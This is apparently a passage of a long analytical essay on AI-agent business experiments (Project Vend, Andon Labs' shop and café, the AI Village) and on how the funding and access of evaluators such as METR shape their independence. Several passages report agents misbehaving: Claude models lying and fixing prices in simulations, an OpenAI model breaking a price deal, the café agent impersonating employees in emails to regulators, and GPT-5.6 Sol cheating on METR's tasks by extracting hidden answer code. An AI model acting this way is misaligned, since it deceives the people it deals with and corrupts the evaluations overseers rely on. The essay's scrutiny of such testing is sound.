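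Anthropic argues that many of the failures came from the set-up, since the agent lacked good tools and its training as a helpful assistant made it give in to customers. It says better prompts, better tools and perhaps training that rewards sound business decisions could fix much of that, and that models were also improving quickly in general, including at tasks with long histories. It adds that companies could adopt an imperfect AI manager as long as it competes with human performance at a lower cost in some cases.

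Evidence from the shop mainly supports the first step. Claudius found suppliers of obscure products quickly but was very bad at pricing and at saying no, which looks more like a flaw in training and equipment than a general inability to do the job. The second and third steps relied on experience from elsewhere, as Anthropic more or less acknowledged by citing the gains that better tools had brought in other domains. The fourth step is about costs, and the write-up has no data on them.

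Anthropic made two separate claims, one about the present and one about the future. It had said beforehand that a failure would imply models were not yet ready to manage a business, and it stuck to that after the loss, writing that it would not hire Claudius. Its claim that AI managers were coming was a forecast that better tools and models would fix many of the failures. It is therefore too harsh to object that the result made no difference to the conclusion, even though Anthropic could apparently have cited either a profit or a loss as evidence that AI managers were coming.

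That forecast has been fairly accurate. The shop's weekly losses largely disappeared within months, though nobody can say which change was responsible. The agent at Andon Labs' Stockholm café has also done work much closer to a middle manager's than choosing snacks. By June 2026, according to Lichtenberg, it had advertised for a barista, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made job offers.

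The step about cost remains the weak one. Testing it would require comparing an agent with a competent human manager, including the computing bill and the wages of everyone who corrects the agent's mistakes. Petersson's remark to Fortune implies that the vending machine has already passed such a test. Yet in the Latent Space interview he judged that models on the simulated Vending-Bench still earned far less than a decent human would, and the human figure was the founders' best guess. The two statements could both be true, because they concern different tasks and the office shop had been tuned for a year.

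Anthropic sells models to businesses, so it has an obvious interest in people believing that they will soon manage things. But the write-up also warned about lost jobs and about criminals using such agents to raise money, which marketing material would probably leave out.

### What the partnership bought and where Anthropic had control

Anthropic gave Andon Labs premises safe from vandals and a large staff who would put up with a bad shop and attack it for fun. Andon Labs could instead have rented a room and paid for Claude like any other customer, as it later did with a shop of its own. Andon Labs supplied the engineering and daily labour, and Anthropic's December write-up credits it with building the hardware and software and keeping the shelves full. Andon Labs' founders also told Latent Space that an early selling point for developers was that the machines got researchers to chat more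 with their own models and see how they behaved in unfamiliar conditions.

Andon Labs, where Y Combinator lists ten people, is much smaller than Anthropic, which was a paying customer before the shop existed. That gives Anthropic several ways to shape what the public learns, whether or not it uses them.

The AI company hosting an experiment can limit what the agent is able to do. Andon Labs' founders said that AI companies move slowly and that their bureaucracy makes additions such as a camera impossible, so the firm built a less restricted agent, "Bengt", for its own office. They described the bureaucracy as a nuisance, not an attempt to hide anything. Even so, a host that forbids a feature also prevents the failures that would come with it, such as an agent misusing a camera.

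Anthropic also chose which episodes and measures to include in its own write-ups. Andon Labs' safety report offers a partial check, but it pools incidents from the seven machines and doesn't name the host companies. One extract comes from an agent that calls its business "Vendings and Stuff", the name of Anthropic's shop. Another agent in the report uses the same name but runs on an OpenAI model, so readers can't tell from the name where an incident took place.

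Formal agreements can also restrict what evaluation firms say. Neither Anthropic's write-ups nor the safety report sets out who paid whom for Project Vend, or whether Anthropic could review or veto what Andon Labs published about it. The Latent Space interview gives some of the terms for a different job, testing Anthropic's model Mythos before its release. A confidentiality agreement let Andon Labs' founders repeat only what Anthropic's system card (the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and risks) had already disclosed. When an interviewer asked whether different instructions would have changed the model's aggressive behaviour in the simulated vending business, Petersson couldn't comment on Mythos, but he said that other models stopped behaving badly when told that only their ethics counted towards their score. Anthropic had itself published the worrying result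 about Mythos, but the agreement kept listeners from learning how far that result depended on the wording of the test.

None of the accounts by Anthropic, Andon Labs, Lewis-Kraus or Latent Space shows Anthropic changing a figure, cutting an episode or blocking a report about the shop. Andon Labs has also published unflattering findings about Claude, which is some evidence of its independence. In *AI misbehaviour in the wild from Andon Labs Safety Report*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it announced that it would periodically share alarming incidents from its machines, and several of the first batch involved Claude models. The founders told Latent Space that in their simulations every Claude model since Opus 4.6 had lied and fixed prices, while recent models from OpenAI and Google almost never did. A startup afraid of offending Anthropic would probably not volunteer that comparison. Andon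 Labs' simulations have also produced unflattering results for Anthropic's rivals. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a later round in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

Self-censorship is harder to rule out. A small firm that hopes to keep a large customer may drop an awkward finding without being asked, which would leave no trace in a contract or an email. Andon Labs' public criticism of Claude makes this less likely for the shop and the simulations, but it is weak evidence about the startup's private work for Anthropic, such as the early tests of dangerous capabilities, where outsiders have no published results to examine.

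## How agent evaluation startups earn money and what publicity is worth to them

Those private tests are also Andon Labs' main business. A handful of developers pay it to find out what a model might do before they release it, and they have a large say in how much of the results becomes public. New customers are therefore hard to win, because the firm can't show them much of its past work. It can show them a shop, a café or a free benchmark, which is probably the simplest commercial explanation for why a software-testing company of about ten people also sells candles and coffee.

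### Where the money can come from

When a developer commissions a test, it gives the evaluation firm access to a model, and the firm builds tasks, runs them and reports the results. This work has few possible customers, and each could build similar tests itself. Losing one customer could cost a small firm much of its income.

A firm that builds tests can also sell training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises a task and gets a reward for doing it well. The two are nearly the same software. A simulated vending business, for example, is already scored in dollars, which a developer could use as the reward. Demand is large. The Information reported in September 2025 that leaders at Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. But if a firm sells both, a model that has practised in its environment will probably do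 well on its similar test, and outsiders who see the score may not know why. Andon Labs' Y Combinator profile mentions evaluation, research and the firm's own businesses, but no environments for sale.

Investors are another source of money. Andon Labs joined Y Combinator's Winter 2024 batch, when the standard investment was $500,000. Of that, $125,000 bought 7% of the company, and the rest converted into shares at a price set later. Andon Labs doesn't seem to have announced a larger funding round. Venture investors need a few of their companies to grow enormously, which is hard for a firm with five or six possible customers, so they tend to favour a product that the firm can sell to thousands of businesses.

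### From commissioned tests to Pion

Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund met at high school in Sweden and started the company in late 2023. According to Sources, their explicit goal from the beginning was "the safe autonomous organization", a business that agents run without people. *When AI Agents Run Businesses*, The Indie Feed's summary of their June 2026 interview with Latent Space, instead reports that they began with tests of dangerous capabilities for developers such as Anthropic, and that this work led them to autonomous companies. It is hard to tell whether the tests paid for an ambition they already had or gave them that ambition, because people often remember their plans as tidier than they were.

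The founders' first public success, Vending-Bench, had a slow start. It was also expensive to run because the first version didn't use prompt caching, which lowers the price of text a model has already processed. A public benchmark like this earns nothing directly. The firm pays for it in the hope that people will notice, as they eventually did with Vending-Bench.

The office vending machines earned very little either. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) counts more than 500 users, so the $14,000 in total sales came to about $28 per user. An undated hiring page at Y Combinator listed a team of eight and advertised jobs at $5,000 to $6,000 a month. At $5,000 each, eight people would cost $40,000 a month, so the machines' total sales would have covered about ten days of wages, before the cost of stock. At the same rate, Y Combinator's $500,000 would last about a year. The company signed a three-year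 lease in San Francisco roughly two years after receiving that money, so by then it presumably had substantial fees from developers or unannounced investment.

Andon Market and the Stockholm café followed in April 2026. The founders choose types of business partly by which ones "best tell the story of AI capabilities", in The Indie Feed's words, and they have no interest in trading stocks. An agent can trade without premises or staff, so ruling out trading makes more sense for a firm that wants to show people something than for one that mainly wants its agents to make money. It may also be good science, since luck plays a large part in trading results. Petersson's standard for a true AI-run business is one that people would start in order to make money rather than as a research experiment, and none of the firm's businesses has clearly met it.

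Pion, which Andon Labs opened to outsiders in September 2026, is the company's first project with an obvious mass market. It gives agents email, a phone, banking, a web browser and secure computers, so that an owner can hand a business over to them. Outsiders have to join a waiting list. In an announcement quoted by Slashdot, Andon Labs said it wanted to enable far more real-world experiments, in far more fields, than it could run itself. Andon Labs' own businesses run on Pion, so the shop and the café have also served as development work for a product. A software company might regard their losses as an ordinary development cost.

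### What the shop and the café cost

Screens inside Andon Market show its sales to the dollar. An SFGate reporter who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon about five months after the opening found no other customers. The original $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, interviewed a clerk who was an hour into a shift. Two people had come in, and both had taken free pins and stickers without buying anything. The clerk called the agent a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off, but said it felt almost like running the store alongside an AI with a checklist.

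A drop of $40,000 in five months is $8,000 a month, which seems too low for a shop in an expensive neighbourhood. The agent hired two full-time workers, who would cost about $33,000 over those five months at San Francisco's minimum wage of a little over $19 an hour. That leaves $7,000, plus sales revenue, for rent, stock and computing. As the workers' formal employer, Andon Labs may well pay their wages, the rent or both from another account, in which case the shop has cost the firm more than the screens show.

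Andon Labs also made the shop less efficient on purpose. Customers have to pick up a telephone and tell the agent what they are buying. The shop reportedly has no technical need for this, and the firm reportedly wants people to experience checking out with an AI. When SFGate's reporter tried to buy an Olipop soda, the agent replied that it didn't sell lollipops. The clerk could have sold the drink faster but wasn't allowed to. An owner who cared only about profit would have let the clerk do it, so the shop's losses are slightly weaker evidence about the agent's ability than they seem. Here, the interest in showing off the technology makes the results look worse, not better as people usually suspect.

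Two news sites ran opposite headlines about the café's finances within three days. On 12 May 2026, Landymore wrote for Futurism that the agent, Mona, was "inexorably" driving the café out of business. On 15 May, the payments news site PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), which reported revenue of 44,000 kronor, about $4,659, for the first two weeks. Landymore used slightly later figures from the Associated Press, with $5,700 in sales and more than $16,000 of the $21,000 budget gone.

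Neither headline was well supported. Revenue of $333 a day doesn't show whether the café was profitable, and a new café always spends money before it earns any. Landymore wrote that three quarters of the budget had disappeared and blamed needless supplies. The AP reported in *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) that much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs. PYMNTS also mentioned a deadline for a $13,000 deposit among Mona's first tasks. If the deposit came out of the budget, it accounts for about four fifths of the missing $16,000, and tenants normally get their deposit back when they leave.

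Two unusual deals helped the café's early revenue. One customer paid $952 for 300 codes to give away, each redeemable for a cup of coffee. A startup bought some of the café's publicity by paying $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the two-week total includes both payments, they made up about 27% of it.

That kind of demand doesn't last. Thirteen days after Andon Market opened, its agent posted *On Running a Real Business*, which predicted that novelty would bring people in once but could not sustain a three-year lease. The prediction fits the café well. Tuutti reported that by November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Even at $10 a sale, that is less than $100 a day, under a third of the early average. The café had less than $5,000 left in May, and ten sales a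 day don't cover a barista's wages, so Andon Labs has almost certainly put in more money since.

### What the coverage is worth

Andon Labs lost at least $56,000 on the two businesses ($40,000 on the shop by September and $16,000 on the café by May), and they brought it coverage from the Associated Press, Agence France-Presse, Fortune and many others. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) appeared within weeks of the shop's opening. In September the broadcaster Kim Komando, who is carried by more than 510 US radio stations according to her website, released an episode about the shop called *World's first AI store manager*. A full-page advertisement in a national newspaper can cost more than the two businesses lost.

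Andon Labs produces much of the material for this coverage. On 14 August it published a blog post about its agent's decision to fire a shop worker. The business magazine Inc. picked up the story, and SFGate mentioned it in the September article that Slashdot summarised. Even Barmann, who considered the shop a marketing tool, wrote about it for the local news site SFist on 19 August. A shop is useful for publicity because something happens in it every week, whereas a finished benchmark usually makes news only when a new model gets a score.

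The coverage is worth something to the firm only if it changes what a few people do, such as a researcher looking for a job, an investor, or somebody at a developer who chooses outside testers. Most people who hear about an AI shopkeeper on the radio will never commission a safety test, so it would be a mistake to value the coverage at the price of equivalent advertising, as IBM seems to have done with Deep Blue.

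Publicity could cover the shop's known losses by bringing in just a few hires or contracts. Recruiters often charge around 20% of a new employee's first-year salary. The highest salary Andon Labs has advertised is $12,000 a month, or $144,000 a year, so a recruiter would charge about $28,800 for such a hire. Two hires at that salary who applied because they had read about the shop would save the firm $57,600, slightly more than the known losses. One extra contract with a developer might also be enough, though nobody has published what these contracts pay. How many hires or contracts the coverage brought in is also unknown, so this calculation shows only that few would be needed.

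There is better evidence that developers pay attention. Andon Labs now has vending machines at OpenAI and xAI as well as Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shared its results for GPT-5.5 with a jab at Anthropic. But those results came from Vending-Bench, a simulation that costs far less than a lease in San Francisco. The simulation might have been enough if the aim were only to impress developers.

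Pion makes publicity among small-business owners more valuable to Andon Labs. A bookshop owner would not commission a test of dangerous capabilities, but might want an agent to handle suppliers. Radio coverage that was nearly worthless to the company as a testing firm could therefore bring sign-ups for Pion. Andon Labs hasn't said how many people have joined the waiting list.

Some of the coverage also makes the agents sound more capable than they are. According to the description of the Komando episode, for example, Luna used the $100,000 to sign a lease, but the founders signed it. There is no sign that Andon Labs planted the mistake, and SFGate's complaint about people rubber-stamping the agent's decisions shows that a reporter who visits can form the opposite impression. But a firm that sells agents benefits from such exaggerations whether or not it causes them.

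### What the firm tells safety readers and executives

In its August 2025 safety report, Andon Labs wrote that its agents were "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves". The company said they planned badly, often put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and had made no meaningful profit even with regular help from staff. In June 2026, Petersson told an audience of chief operating officers that humans probably couldn't do much better than the vending machine at Anthropic. Lichtenberg reported Petersson's rough estimates that something like Walmart could run without people in two years and health care in five. Petersson also warned that established companies could face competitors with no human staff, and advised executives to build a "shadow copy" of their company, let an AI run it in parallel, and see where it failed.

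The difference between what the firm told safety researchers and what it told customers may reflect the field's progress in the nine months between the two statements, rather than a different message for each audience. The August report describes agents running on models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, while Andon Market opened with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In between, Anthropic's office shop had also moved from losses to steady weekly profits. The statements also cover different things, since the report is about seven machines and Petersson was praising one.

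Petersson also told the executives about the agent's weaknesses. It did better in simpler businesses, and the café and the shop were messier than the vending machine. In Fortune's trial before the conference, the agent buying the supplies lost track of orders, recorded purchases that it hadn't made, and then bought everything in a rush the night before. Petersson admitted that it got overwhelmed when people asked it for a hundred things at once. He brought the product to a room full of journalists who wanted to break it, so he probably wasn't trying to hide its faults.

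The estimates for Walmart and health care are harder to defend, because Andon Labs' experiments don't support them. A good year for one vending machine is very little evidence about a retailer with more than two million employees, and the firm's own café had used up most of its starting budget by then. Petersson offered the numbers as rough guesses, and they may turn out to be right given how fast models have improved.

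Three months after Petersson advised executives to build a shadow copy, Andon Labs opened a platform for handing a company over to agents, which is close to what an executive who took the advice would need. Petersson may have been preparing the market, or may have recommended what the firm was already doing and believed in, and the timing fits both explanations. Andon Labs now has a financial interest in executives following the advice, which an evaluation firm without a product to sell would not have.

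This interest also changes how bad news affects the firm. If an agent gives away its stock, a business that tests models gains from the story, because it shows why developers need tests. The same story could put off an owner who is considering Pion. So far, Andon Labs has mostly had an incentive to talk about failures. That incentive will weaken as more of its income comes from running other people's companies, so its future safety reports will test its candour more than its past ones did.

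### The firm's defence

Andon Labs says it builds and runs autonomous businesses to expose safety problems before they can cause widespread harm. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders added that they don't want to open a worldwide chain of AI-run shops and believe this future is coming regardless. Opening Pion, a platform for other people's businesses, is consistent with that statement, but it means the founders are now helping to bring about the future they describe as inevitable.

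Some evidence supports the claim that these experiments expose problems. In Stockholm, according to PYMNTS, Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. A simulation would probably have missed this unless its designers had thought to include regulators, and it is better to discover such behavior in a small café than in a hospital. Mona also missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery. Those two failures mostly confirm what the vending machines had already shown, that agents forget what they have done.

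Andon Labs is open about many of its failures. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quoted the firm's own account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, which the staff thought would make them explode. A firm that only wanted to advertise its agents could have left this out. Yet such failures also attract attention. The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them, and the wire report that Nova News ran as *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* mentioned the shelf.

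Companies that publish their losses can therefore still have an interest in publicity, and they can exaggerate the losses to some extent. In the safety report's most expensive example, an agent sold store credit at a rate of $50 for $1. A customer ordered $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then paid the $1,000 out of the new credit. The report calls this a direct loss of $49,000, three and a half times what all seven machines had sold. But store credit costs a shop nothing until somebody spends it, and the agent later cancelled orders from the same promotion after asking Andon Labs for guidance. The real loss was probably small, as a careful reader can work out from the parts of the conversation included in the report, though the agent still showed terrible judgment.

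### Firms with other incomes

LMArena gets much more direct value from the public than Andon Labs does. Visitors to LMArena's website compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes. The company, which grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, raised $100 million in May 2025 at a valuation of $600 million, before it had a paid product. It began selling evaluations to developers and other businesses that September, and by the end of the year customers were buying them at a rate of about $30 million a year. Each vote adds to the data behind these evaluations. Visitors to Andon Market may buy something, but they are mostly useful to Andon Labs as part of a story that brings it publicity.

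LMArena has reason to be cautious because it needs developers to keep submitting models and paying for evaluations, but also needs the public to trust that payment doesn't buy a better rank. Andon Labs faces a similar tension, though with far less money at stake, and has partly eased it by publicly criticising its best-known customer.

METR, a Berkeley research group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, has gone further in separating its income from the companies it studies. It is a nonprofit funded by donations and doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations. It therefore has no contract to lose if a finding annoys a developer, and it has no product whose sales depend on agents doing well. But it has accepted free model access and computing credits, which developers can withdraw as easily as a contract.

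## Nonprofit experimenters, their donors and their access to models

A nonprofit that tests AI agents needs donors to pay its staff and models that developers control, but it doesn't need anyone to buy an agent or commission a test. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, but much of its work depends on models and documents that developers show to very few outsiders. The AI Village uses models that anyone can buy, but it has had to keep looking for funds.

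### How the AI Village works

The AI Village has run every weekday since 1 April 2025, according to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*. It began with four agents and now has more than 15, which work for four hours a day. Each has its own Linux computer and a Google account, and they talk to one another in a group chat. An agent sees a screenshot, chooses an action such as a click, and gets a new screenshot showing the result. Every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to write down what to remember before it starts afresh. Agents sometimes leave out important facts, such as having a Twitter account.

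Staff usually set a new goal each Monday, such as organising a park clean-up or competing to sell merchandise, and then send one to four steering messages during the week. Until August 2025, people had far more influence because any viewer could write in the chat. They rescued stuck agents, sent them on errands and occasionally trolled them. AI Digest closed the chat once the agents could manage alone. It now also approves or rejects the agents' messages to strangers, because agents often overestimated how useful their emails would be.

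The AI Village's stated purpose is to find out what benchmarks miss. Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that ordinary tests show whether a model can solve a coding problem, but not what it does when given a computer, internet access and a goal such as raising money for charity.

AI Digest has since tried to address one of Becker's doubts, whether outsiders could trust the set-up to show what the models can do. It added a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5, running in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Over four months, the staff noticed no major difference between the two copies. The check covered only one model and relied on impressions rather than scores, but it would probably have exposed a badly flawed scaffold.

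AI Digest has also given researchers more than a year of the agents' transcripts. As a charity, it can do this more easily than the companies behind Project Vend, because it has no product to protect and its agents mostly talk to one another rather than to employees.

### One large donor and three budgets

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, recommended a $550,000 grant to Sage for public explainers and demonstrations of AI capabilities on AI Digest. AI Digest received the money in 2024, before the AI Village opened, so the funder was paying for communication and not for this experiment. Open Philanthropy also gave another $550,000 to Sage's forecasting projects. It became Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

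In mid-2025, AI Digest offered donors three budgets for the 12 months from May. They covered all its work, including the AI Village.

| Scenario | Total | Staff (full-time equivalent) | Marketing | Running the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | $0.8 million | 2.75 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Growth | $1.5 million | 4.75 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Ambitious growth | $2.3 million | 6.75 | $100,000 | $90,000 |

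Spending on models less than doubles from the smallest budget to the largest, while marketing spending grows tenfold and becomes the larger of the two. This makes sense for an organisation that wants to inform people, although AI Digest asked separately for about $500,000 a year to run the AI Village around the clock.

Open Philanthropy's grant investigator tentatively indicated that the organization might cover the whole Continuation budget or fall $100,000 to $200,000 short, so it would have supplied at least three quarters of the total. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports new technologies, expected to give $100,000 for the AI Village, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given $20,000. Among individuals, Daniel Kokotajlo gave $100,000, Erik Jenner $25,000 and Thomas Larsen $10,000, while Becker directed $71,700 to the project, at least part of it from a grantmaking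 budget. These four contributions total about $207,000, which would pay for extra computing or another employee but wouldn't replace the main donor. It isn't clear how much Open Philanthropy gave in the end.

Binksmith puts the current cost of computing and infrastructure at about $10,000 a month and asks readers for donations, but does not mention the research credits that AI Digest had hoped to get from developers. The charity may therefore be paying for its models like any other customer. If costs rose in proportion to hours, running for 168 hours a week instead of 20 would cost about $1 million a year. A developer that covered this would be giving more than the Continuation budget. If it gave credits only for its own models, agents using those models would become the cheapest to run, which could affect how many of them took part and for how long.

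### What donors want to see

Donors usually have a theory of change, an account of how their money will produce the result they want. AI Digest's theory was that a large audience among the educated public and policy professionals would eventually lead governments and AI companies to make better decisions. Its first principle for its explainers was to show rather than tell, and another was to leave readers with accurate beliefs that also apply elsewhere.

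Suppose an agent completes 95 of 100 routine errands, misses four, and on the last one falsely reports that it has won a prize. The false report makes the best story, but the 95 successes matter more to someone who wants to know how reliable agents are. If a donor judges the project by the size of its audience, the staff have a reason to write about the prize, and they can do so without saying anything false.

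Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who advises the AI Village and had suggested the idea to Sage, argued in a public pitch that the project might make AI progress vivid. Kokotajlo compared it to a row of pictures that successive versions of the image generator Midjourney had made from the same prompt, which show progress in a way that revenue figures and test scores can't. Agents attempting open-ended projects year after year might do the same. Kokotajlo guessed that funders of AI safety should spend about $4 million a year on the project. At that point the agents had achieved modest results, raising about $2,000 for charity and drawing 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park.

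Critics replied that AI companies already produced plenty of flashy demonstrations, and that more hype would help them raise money. Some also worried that a good test of agents would show developers which weaknesses to fix. Another reader feared that people who saw an agent get lost in its own documents would decide agents were useless and stop paying attention.

Kokotajlo took the worry about helping developers more seriously than the worry about adding to hype. He argued that companies already had enough hype that a little more would hardly matter, while the public stood to learn a lot. He accepted that helping developers was a real drawback, but said in the pitch that the same objection would apply to METR and other serious evaluators, whose work he judged worthwhile on balance. That comparison persuades only people who already approve of METR, and one critic replied that capability tests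 were probably harmful in general.

The disagreement about hype is partly factual, and a survey could test that part. It could ask people what they think agents can do, both before and after they follow the AI Village for a month, and compare their answers with the agents' record. AI Digest instead planned to collect anecdotes of influential use, such as the UK civil service using its explainers in training, and said it didn't want to optimise too hard for page views. Such anecdotes show that the material reached important people, but not whether it made their beliefs more accurate.

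The articles listed in AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* suggest that its vivid accounts of agents don't flatter them. One article has the subtitle "A barking simpleton", and another covers the "drama and dysfunction" of two Gemini models. Others cover lies the agents told and the finding that more capable agents raised less money. A customer who sells agents would probably prefer success stories, but a donor who wants to interest the public may be just as happy with an entertaining failure.

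A donor who fears AI might also want alarming results. One supporter asked AI Digest for less "cute" reporting and more about cheating. AI Digest gave two examples of bad behaviour but replied that it had reported mostly cooperative, clumsy agents because that was how they had mostly behaved. Becker wanted science from the AI Village, calling it one of the most interesting science projects in AI, "not comms", and guessed that other grantmakers, and perhaps the staff, saw it mainly as communication. The comparison of scaffolds and the release of the transcripts have since brought the project closer to what Becker hoped for.

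Supporters can also affect the experiment itself. Some people in the AI safety community helped the agents with their projects, which made it harder to tell how an agent would fare among strangers. One venue in that community declined to host an event for the agents, partly because holding it there felt more fake than holding it at a mainstream venue.

### What a developer can withhold

The AI Village adds new models from the leading developers after their release. A developer can retire an old model, which is the usual reason an agent leaves the AI Village, or it could close a customer's account. But it can't easily keep a released model away from testers as a group. It has even less control over an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run.

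| What a tester needs | Who can get it | How the tester could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model | Anyone with suitable computers | Hardly at all, once they have a copy |
| A released commercial model | Any paying customer | The developer retires it or closes the account |
| Free credits | Testers the developer chooses | The developer stops giving them, and the tester has to pay |
| An unreleased version or a model's raw reasoning | Testers the developer chooses | The developer refuses, and no amount of money replaces it |
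| Incident records and other internal data | Testers the developer chooses, usually under a confidentiality agreement | The same |

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 entries for its evaluations of models, 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three had no company involvement, and all cover open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

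METR refuses payment from developers but acknowledges "significant free tokens" from them, tokens being the units of text by which developers charge. It uses these for engineering and research as well as evaluations, so losing them would raise its everyday costs. With $71 million in commitments, it could presumably buy many of them instead, but it could not buy early access to a developer's next model.

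METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much such access can matter. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw text of the model's reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about its risks. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) that it completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, over 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours, with a very large margin of error, if the affected attempts are excluded.

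METR didn't consider any of these numbers reliable. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others at software and research tasks, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other scores OpenAI had shared. A paying customer could repeat much of the testing after the release, but would have to rely on METR's account of any evidence OpenAI kept private.

Access to models also brings secrecy. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved with an unreleased model know about it, and they discuss it by codename. METR's confidentiality policy also covers its funding and its relationships with developers.

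### Who can change the report

AI Digest needs no developer's permission to publish a transcript. METR's freedom to publish varies from one job to the next.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said it had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and that their review had not changed its conclusions or tone. It also told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that nobody should treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI let METR publish that it had detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The redactions from METR's earlier report on GPT-5 seem to have been minor too. Sato, who works at METR, listed them as details of a checklist, some longer extracts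 of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report.

The terms were looser for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined how AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape human control. The companies could not veto the report, but they could remove their own non-public information, and any company could drop out without METR telling the public. METR acknowledged that needing good relations with the companies affected the report. It had a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

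Leaving out a claim that one can't defend is good practice anyway. Letting companies withdraw without disclosure is more worrying, because a company that expected a bad result could leave, and readers would see only the results of those that stayed. Four of the largest developers stayed, but readers can't tell whether another withdrew.

By November 2026, METR had negotiated a right to say when redactions mattered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing what had been removed.

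Its companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), partly disagreed with the company. METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The right to redact therefore did not stop METR from publishing an unwelcome opinion, but it left outsiders with less evidence for judging who was right.

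Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's in October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Gyges had already objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. This is a good reason not to call METR a regulator, but a weaker reason to dismiss its findings, since people who work inside a company can learn much more than a paying customer can.

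### Donors with stakes in developers

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation is Good Ventures. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Bass (2026), a hostile critic of Anthropic, alleged on the social network X that Good Ventures' Anthropic shares had grown from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later and made up most of its portfolio. Bass concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll".

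That is not literally true, since METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The argument for indirect dependence is that if the shares rise, the foundation has more to give away, so its grantees may benefit from Anthropic's success. But a single critical report is unlikely to move the share price much, and a grantee's next grant depends far more on what the funder thinks of its work. A funder worried about dangerous AI might well reward a critical report. The money would bias an evaluation only if the evaluator expected the funder to punish bad news about Anthropic, and Bass's figures are not evidence of that. Because a foundation holds the shares, gains also pay for grants rather than enriching the donor, although the foundation still has an interest in the shares' value.

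METR's published list of supporters doesn't include Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds that could pass on money from other donors. Some of the listed supporters also have ties to Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Schmidt Sciences co-founder Eric Schmidt took part in it.

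AI Digest has a more direct link to Good Ventures, because its largest donor was Open Philanthropy. A bias towards Anthropic would most likely appear in AI Digest's comparisons of Claude with the other models in the AI Village, which outside researchers can now check against the transcripts.

Nonprofits would find it hard to avoid every donor with such a stake. Manifund, a platform for funding projects, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025, nearly seven times as much as Longview Philanthropy, another large funder. Manifund expects $250 million in 2026 from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large part of OpenAI. Disclosure at least lets outsiders see how much a group depends on each donor. Epoch AI, a research group whose FrontierMath benchmark OpenAI helped to fund, lists in *Funders* the date and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more, including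 $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. METR names many supporters but doesn't say how much each gave.

METR has become stricter about donations from AI developers' employees, who often own shares in their employers. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said in an earlier forum post that METR was open to such donations if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. METR now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier AI company.

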